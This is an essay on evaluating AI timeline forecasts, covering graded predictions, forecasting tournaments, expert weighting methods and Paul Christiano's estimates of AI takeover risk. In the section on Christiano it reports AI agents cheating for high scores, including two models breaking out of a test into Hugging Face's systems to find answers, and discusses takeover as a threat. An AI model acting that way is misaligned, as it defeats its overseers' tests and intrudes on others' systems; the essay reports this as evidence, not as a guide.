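Of the 95 predictions, 34 put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away to be refuted during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

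Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. The authors had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were therefore on both sides of the comparison, because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups:

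| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the smallest has fewer than ten people. The two kinds of researcher probably differ because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

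Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 whose dates had already passed. The two sets looked alike, so they suspected that the newer predictions had the same flaws as the failed ones. AI Impacts found a selection effect that undermines this argument. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 a third of forecasters said AI was ten years away, a third said twenty and a third said thirty. If AI hasn't arrived by 2011, the failures include all the forecasts from 1980, the ten- and twenty-year forecasts from 1990, and the ten-year forecasts from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts are. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the whole set, even if forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the two sets look the same, the newer forecasts must follow a different pattern from the older ones.

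AI Impacts' cleaned version of the data, which has 65 entries after removing duplicates and survey results, gives better evidence that people pick dates by habit. Forecasters before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. This can also be rational, because someone who sees the same small chance of a breakthrough every year will always expect the same wait.

The collection can't show how accurate the forecasts were, because until AI arrives, a date can be shown to be too early but not right or too late. Many of the dates haven't passed yet. Armstrong's median year was 2030, both before and after the cleaning. People who volunteer a date in public tend to give an early one, though AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates the resulting error at less than a decade.

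### The 2022 tournament

A proper test requires forecasters to give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds.

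By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
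| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate was sound, events they considered as unlikely as the Olympiad result should happen about once in 43 cases. One such surprise could be bad luck, but four in the same direction are harder to explain that way. The four aren't independent, though, because one unexpected advance in language models could have caused them all.

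The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better score on AI is therefore only weak evidence that they understood it better. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

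Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group of forecasters. The institute's median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Even so, the median didn't beat a formula that extended current trends, and there was only weak evidence that it beat one that assumed no change. Individual forecasters beat neither formula. This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.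 Assuming no change works well on such questions, but it would have missed every result in the table.

The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger to trust. If the more accurate forecasters had been consistently more or less worried about human extinction than the others, that would have been some reason to move towards their view. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. The same people also forecast a question that will be settled much sooner, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

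### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's forecasters weren't the first to underestimate AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had asked professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH and MMLU, and in a later contest he asked about 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress both times, and that AI experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. Neither group has been reliably better at forecasting AI.

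A group with very different views did much better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Most were junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their answers once the year was over:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
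|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
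| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, though their near-perfect combined forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median from afterwards was about 10% too high, so the two errors cancelled out when the forecasts were combined.

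A minority of participants, possibly the more careful ones, also chose to give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did, so they were much better calibrated than those of the energy experts described above. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did. Many participants had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

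Forecasters were less accurate about AI's dangers. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had reasoned that AI wouldn't invent new threats, but had overlooked the help it could give to people with only basic training.

Epoch AI then split the participants by when they expected HLMI. Those who said 2030 or earlier had forecast faster progress on the benchmarks. They averaged −0.014 on the research-related benchmarks, while those with later dates averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard where scores run from about −6 to 2. A gap this small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

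### Forecasts for 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded more recent forecasts in October, including his own. Benjamin Todd had published a long case for taking AGI by 2030 seriously and joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in August 2025. He found that almost everybody had been too slow:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
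|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
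| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. AI Digest's readers had been closer months earlier, with less information. The difference may lie in how each group treated the recent trend. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

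Even *AI 2027*, which has otherwise predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

These misses look somewhat worse than they were because some of the tests changed after people had made their forecasts. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which raised scores, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, and METR had revised its tasks. Part of the later rise in scores may come from these changes.

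Todd also graded many of the forecasts before their deadlines. A forecast of $90 billion in revenue by December is known to be too low as soon as revenue passes that figure in July, but nobody can call a forecast of $225 billion too high until the year ends. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was $225 billion, and he suspects it was too optimistic. An early check of forecasts like these finds the ones that were too low first, whereas an early check of arrival dates finds the ones that were too early, because they come due first. This partly explains why lists of old AI predictions mostly show people expecting progress too soon, while reviews of recent benchmark forecasts mostly show people underestimating it.

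### Forecasts about mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a long-range AI forecast that has already met its test. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. Forecasters had expected a much longer wait:

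| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve an open problem of this rank | 50% by about 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus users | Solve one without help and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | Solve one or give substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | Solve one | 7% by December 2027 |

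The first row is from the AI Impacts survey that put HLMI at 2042, with the figure taken from Todd. The second is from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and the third is from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The conditions differ, and the second row has the strictest ones because a journal can take years to publish a proof.

The researchers expected to wait 29 years. If the solution holds up, they waited less than two. Does that prove them wrong? A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so one early success isn't a contradiction. How surprising it was depends on the rest of the curve. If someone thought the chance was the same every year and reached 50% after 29 years, the chance of success within the first 21 months would be

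1 − 0.5^(1.75 ÷ 29) = 4%

The researchers had misjudged how fast AI's mathematical ability was improving. Luck could explain a 4% event on a single problem, but Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Few people had predicted it. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. Many people shared that expectation. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel behind AI100, a study of AI that appears every five years, lists mathematics among the fields that people had believed were beyond AI's reach.

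In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala divided the progress behind this kind of forecast into "grind", which comes from steady work and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. For insight they recommended much wider error bars, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for so long that it suggested to them a proof wasn't close. Their advice was good, but forecasters tend to widen the range only towards later dates, when an insight that nobody can predict may also come next year.

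Mathematics may be among the fields where AI was always going to improve fastest, because a computer can check a proof and try again thousands of times, which it can't do with a legal strategy or a surgical operation. An error of 28 years in this forecast doesn't necessarily mean that every other forecast in the survey is as far off.

### Predictions that came too early

The heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. That didn't happen, and in August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) adds that he offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that almost every year from 2015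 to 2025, Musk also expected fully self-driving cars within about a year.

The best-known forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to grade. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, one participant judged this false by September "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, because a trivial script can produce any number of them. Another replied that Amodei probably did mean lines. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warns that Amodei has a motive to present his forecast as fulfilled, but also that people often misquote him. For example, he said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, and many readers took this as a firm prediction.

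Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That would make them more accurate than the superforecasters over the past year and a half, though their timelines need to be multiplied by up to three. This adjustment matters mainly for forecasts more than a few months ahead. Musk's date of late 2025 was about 20 months away when he gave it, so tripling that time would move the date to April 2029. His first promises about self-driving cars were off by far more than a factor of three, so the rule doesn't hold for every leader or every technology.

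AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher verdict. By September, its editors had resolved five forecasts and found only one correct, a prediction about the Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei's and Musk's forecasts were among the failures. But the editors pick the "loudest" predictions, and five are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate.

Another failure on that list is from Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI. About ten years ago he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Marcus replies in *Promises are cheap* that the number of radiologists is still growing and that some places are short of them. This shows that Hinton's advice would have badly misled students, but it is weaker evidence against his forecast about AI's ability. Reading scans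 is only part of a radiologist's work, so hospitals could need more radiologists even if AI matched them at it.

Forecasters have been most accurate about the economy, where they expected little change. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are.

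The accurate GDP forecasts are weak evidence of who predicts the future better, since almost everyone made the same prediction. The forecasts that could show who is better have not yet been resolved. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study that asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about growth up to 2030. If AI progress is moderate, they expect it to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth. Even if progress is rapid, only the AI industry's specialists expect growth above 4% a year.

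### Why a good record on benchmarks doesn't confirm a date

People with good recent forecasts often have a date for superintelligence too, and it is tempting to trust the date because of the forecasts. How far this is justified depends on whether people with *other* dates would have forecast the same results. Suppose a reader thinks an early-date forecaster and a late-date forecaster equally likely to be right. If both gave a benchmark result a 50% chance, the result leaves the reader exactly where she was. If the first gave it 60% and the second 40%, her confidence in the first should rise to

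0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

Epoch AI's comparison suggests that real cases are closer to the first example. It cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as two people who disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, but that forecast is compatible with fast progress on benchmarks.

Two forecasters can agree on every test result for years and still expect superintelligence at different times. Suppose both expect METR's horizon at 80% success to double every four months from 3 hours in April 2026. One thinks superintelligence needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and so expects it in mid-2029. The other thinks it needs 1,000 working years and expects it in autumn 2032. Their horizon forecasts are identical, so they would score the same until 2029. A third forecaster, who thinks no horizon on tidy software tasks is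 enough, could forecast the horizon equally well and give no date.

The tests themselves may also be a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of clean tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR study which found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed SWE-Bench's automatic checks. Under the maintainers' stricter standard, the time horizon of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

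Forecasters have often expected AI to pass benchmarks later than it did. This is some evidence that their dates for superintelligence are also too late, because an AI that improves faster than expected will reach any fixed level of ability sooner. But AI may also pass a test early because the test required less ability than people assumed. In 1958 a world-champion chess program would have sounded like a machine that could think about almost anything, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess.

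## Whose judgement should count, and how should opinions be combined?

No group of forecasters has yet shown that it can predict when advanced AI will arrive, so readers can't decide whom to believe from past scores alone. They can also consider what kind of experience makes people good at a judgement, and whether anyone has had that experience with AI timelines.

### When experience produces skill

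Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists known for opposite views, worked on this problem together. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, and Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform, even after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

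In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment contains regular signs of what is coming and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because any reliable public sign would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

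A feeling of certainty is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, not on how good it is, so a few weak facts that agree with each other can make someone very sure.

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" sets two conditions for trusting expert intuition: the subject must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. The paper treats long-term political forecasting as impossible, citing Tetlock's study, but his data provide little evidence beyond about five years. AI is also more regular than politics in some respects, as trends in computation and benchmark scores have lasted for years. AI timelines clearly fail the second condition, because advanced AI will arrive only once and nobody has practised dating it and learned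 from the mistakes.

People can still have practised a related skill. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise". Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

### What each group has practised

| Group | Gets quick feedback on | Gets little or none on | Likely bias |
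|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Whether a method works | Progress across the whole field | Judging everything from one speciality |
| Superforecasters | World events in the near future | Technology without a precedent | Expecting too little change |
| Company insiders | How much better the next model is | What superintelligence would require | Financial interest and prior belief that AI is near |

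AI researchers know the technology, but 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging broad trends. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. In 2026, OpenAI predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Both groups were forecasting the automation of their own work, and their forecasts differ so much that at least one is probably far off.

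Of the three groups, superforecasters get the best feedback on their forecasts, but mostly on subjects other than AI. Two sets of them have forecast when AGI will arrive, using the Metaculus definition. Those in the 2022 tournament gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s, while Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave it about the same chance by 2029 in a 2023 forecast. Samotsvety had studied AI much more closely, which might make its forecast more accurate. But its members were already unusually interested in AI, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from knowledge.

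Insiders can see models that the public can't. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration was clear only when METR included unreleased models. A careful outsider with all the public data could therefore have missed it.

Access doesn't make insiders good judges of their own work, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, far above METR's estimate for the company as a whole. The two figures measure different things, since a company needn't speed up as much as its individual staff do. But in an earlier review of Anthropic's claims about risk, METR (2026) found a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because people find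 it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Company leaders also have money at stake, which is a reason to check their forecasts but not to assume the opposite. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Rapid progress appeals to investors. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, which would be an unusual way to promote the company. He gives a 90% chance that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) observes that Anthropic spends more cautiously than his optimism would suggest. That doesn't prove he is exaggerating, because a company that builds for tenfold growth and doesn't get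 it can go bankrupt.

Selection can distort a group's opinion even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of all AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a leading AI company. The share of early-date believers inside the companies is then

(0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36%

The companies would look much more convinced than the rest of the field, although nobody had learned anything by working there.

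### Paul Christiano's warning

Few people have as many of these advantages as Paul Christiano. He helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback that made chatbots usable, led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he gave three lectures in Toronto, in a series named after Geoffrey Hinton, and began by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

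He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) prints the lecture. The September figures in this table are from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and the interview figures are from thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

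| Occasion | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% within a year, 15% within three | All things considered |
| November lecture | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years | Realistic policy responses |
| November lecture | AI takeover | About 50%, no date given | The fastest and easiest path |
| November interview | Loss of control | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | None stated |
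| November interview | Superintelligence | About a third within a year | No slowdown |

He gave no single year for superintelligence. He told the audience that he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to work from, so any number would be somebody's opinion.

It isn't clear how much his estimate rose between September and November. The earlier 4% would already count as "nearer 10% than 1%" if nearness is measured by ratio, because the halfway point is then √(1 × 10) = 3.2%, though the phrase sounds higher. In his second lecture, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said he had raised the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, based on low-confidence data. If a takeover within a year required such acceleration and nothing else had changed, 4% would become 4 × (2/3 ÷ 1/2)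 = 5.3%. A reader who compared only the wording of the two statements might infer a much larger increase.

His main grounds differ in how far outsiders can check them:

- AI made more progress in mathematics in October, he argues, than the field had made in the previous decade, and machine learning may be next. Mathematicians can check the proofs. The comparison with a decade is his own judgement, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that he considers machine learning "messier" and more limited by computing power.
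- On a test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each, the share that AI completes acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. Others can repeat such a test, though it leaves open how much of AI research the same systems could do.
- METR's report on Anthropic also persuaded him that progress was speeding up. Outsiders can't fully check it, and he himself complained that companies hold the key data.
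- Training rewards AI agents for high scores, and some have cheated to get them. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers. The incident is on record, but nobody can test how likely such behaviour is to grow into a takeover.

His estimates are consistent with each other if a takeover would follow soon after superintelligence. A one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, times a 50% chance of takeover on the fastest path, is about 17%, which fits his remark that the risk would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. This consistency shows that he has thought about it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the inputs are right.

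People who know Christiano's work rate him highly. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours calls him one of the most calibrated people he has met. Kahneman and Klein accept using colleagues' opinions to identify experts when the colleagues have seen the results, as firefighters see how far a fire spread under each captain. Christiano's peers have seen his research succeed, but his forecasts of AI takeover can't be checked yet. He says he is happy with many of his past AI predictions, but that his most obvious mistake was expecting progress to be slower than it was.

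He has competing interests. The foundation whose board he joined owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A slowdown of the kind he favours could reduce the stake's value. He also runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI safe, and urgency helps such groups raise money. But he told reporters that the centre's chance of success was closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, and such a low estimate is unlikely to help it raise money.

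The next year will do little to settle whether he is right about takeover. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to one forecaster who sees a 10% risk within a year and another who sees 1%. If nothing happens, her credence in the first falls only to

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%

thezvi, in *AI #194*, expects critics to treat a quiet 2027 as a refutation and argues that it should cost the forecasters only some credibility. The forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If nobody slows down and none arrives within a year, a reader who had given equal credence to forecasts of 33% and 5% should lower her credence in the first to 41%.

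### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" weights experts by how well they answer test questions, rather than by reputation. The questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, which should be the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of her beliefs. If she is well calibrated, the true value will fall below her low estimate 5% of the time, in each of the two intervals between her estimates 45% of the time, and above her high estimate 5% of the time.

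Here are invented results for two experts on 20 questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above the high estimate | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Calibration score | | 0.97 | 0.00014 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by at least this much through bad luck. The organisers calculate

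2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in each interval and pᵢ is the expected share. They then look the result up in a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. To stop experts from scoring well with uselessly wide ranges, they multiply the score by a measure of how narrow the ranges were. Experts with very low calibration scores can get no weight at all. Here, Expert A would count about 7,000 times as much as Expert B if their ranges were equally narrow.

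The method has informed decisions about public health, aviation safety and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The same paper describes a check of 33 professional studies. The check used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to see how well those weights worked.

Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI timelines. A volcanologist can be tested on past eruptions similar to the one she is worried about, but there are no past arrivals of superintelligence. Benchmark scores come in quickly, and organisers could use them to identify people whose ranges are far too narrow. But a good record on benchmarks is a poor guide to who is right about superintelligence. Insiders might already know the next model's scores, so the test would reward access instead of forecasting skill. The calibration score also assumes that the questions are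 independent, whereas one unexpected advance can raise the results on 20 benchmarks at once.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has worked on elicitation methods for decades, thinks experts can be worth asking even if nobody can test them properly. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) warns that elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probabilities out of experts, isn't a cheap replacement for research. He says it should build on the best available studies, and that people should use it only when knowledge would otherwise remain too poor for a decision that can't wait.

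AI timelines meet that last condition, because governments and companies have to prepare before anyone knows the date. But research could answer some of the questions forecasters now guess at, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. Forecasters probably learned more from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic than they would have from another thousand questionnaires. Morgan also wants the procedure to help experts consider all the relevant knowledge systematically, which is hard to do in a survey sent to 20,000 researchers. He leaves open whether to combine experts' answers at all, since an average can hide why they disagree.

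### Why 1,580 opinions may be worth about two

AI Impacts' latest survey drew on 1,580 researchers, which sounds like a lot of evidence. How much it really is depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Treat each answer as the truth plus an error. Suppose that all the errors have the same variance, σ², and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average answer is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

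If the errors were independent, the average of m answers would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent answers the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,580 researchers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,580 ÷ 790.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 10 opinions are worth | 1,580 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,580 |
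| 0.01 | 9.2 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many people answer, a survey is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between respondents' errors. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, removes most of the value of a large survey.

The 0.5 is illustrative, and nobody can measure r for a date that hasn't come. However, r is unlikely to be close to zero, because researchers read the same papers and have made large errors in the same direction before, as with their forecast for mathematics. The formula also assumes an ordinary average and the same correlation between every pair. Answers in years break its assumption of equal variances, since a few respondents named dates thousands of years away. It is therefore safer to apply the formula to the probabilities that people give for one fixed year.

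Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their answers vary widely. If the correlation, r, is 0.5, half of the variance in their errors comes from an error they all share and half from individual differences, and the spread of answers reflects only the individual half. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 15 years. If the errors were independent, the average of 1,580 answers would typically be wrong by less than five months. If r is 0.5, the shared error also has a standard deviation of 15 years, and asking more researchers won't reduce it.

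Surveying different kinds of people adds more information than surveying more people of the same kind. If organisers asked 790 researchers and 790 superforecasters, and their answers had a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, the combined answers would be worth about four independent ones, compared with about two from either group alone.

Opinions can also pass from one expert to another. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) describes how Hinton, who used to say that AI might outsmart people within ten years, heard Christiano speak of 18 months and announced that he would tell the leaders of the European Union. A leader who counted Hinton and Christiano as two sources for the 18-month forecast would be counting one forecast twice. METR's report had just influenced both Christiano and the AI Futures Project. Each had other evidence too, but much of the apparent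 agreement in November came from one company's data.

### When disagreement should widen a forecast

Suppose two forecasters mean the same event, have seen the same evidence and seem equally competent. One expects it in 2029, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the other in 2045, with a standard deviation of 8. A reader who can't tell which is right should give each half of her credence. The variance of her own forecast is the average of their variances plus the variance between their dates:

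(3² + 8²) ÷ 2 + 8² = 100.5

Her standard deviation is therefore 10 years, more than either expert's. Her average date is 2037, but she shouldn't plan around it, because the early forecaster considers it very unlikely and the later forecaster thinks it is probably too soon.

Not every difference in dates should have this effect. If two people are forecasting different events, they may not disagree at all. If one is repeating the other, the second forecast adds no information. A forecaster may also have already taken other people's views into account. Christiano described his 15% as "all-things-considered", so a reader who averages it with the sceptics' figures may be counting the sceptics twice.

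80,000 Hours compares expert disagreement about AI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The passengers shouldn't ignore the danger just because the experts disagree. But the passengers would also want to know who the 30% are, because mechanics who had looked inside the engine would deserve far more than 30% of the weight.

The best argument for deferring to insiders is that they have access to evidence outsiders can't see. METR's researchers, who saw the redacted evidence, have the closest view of how AI progress is happening. Infobae reports that they saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but that they had no confidence in this conclusion because their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Their access gives outsiders a good reason to believe that progress has sped up, but a much weaker reason to accept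 any particular date for superintelligence.

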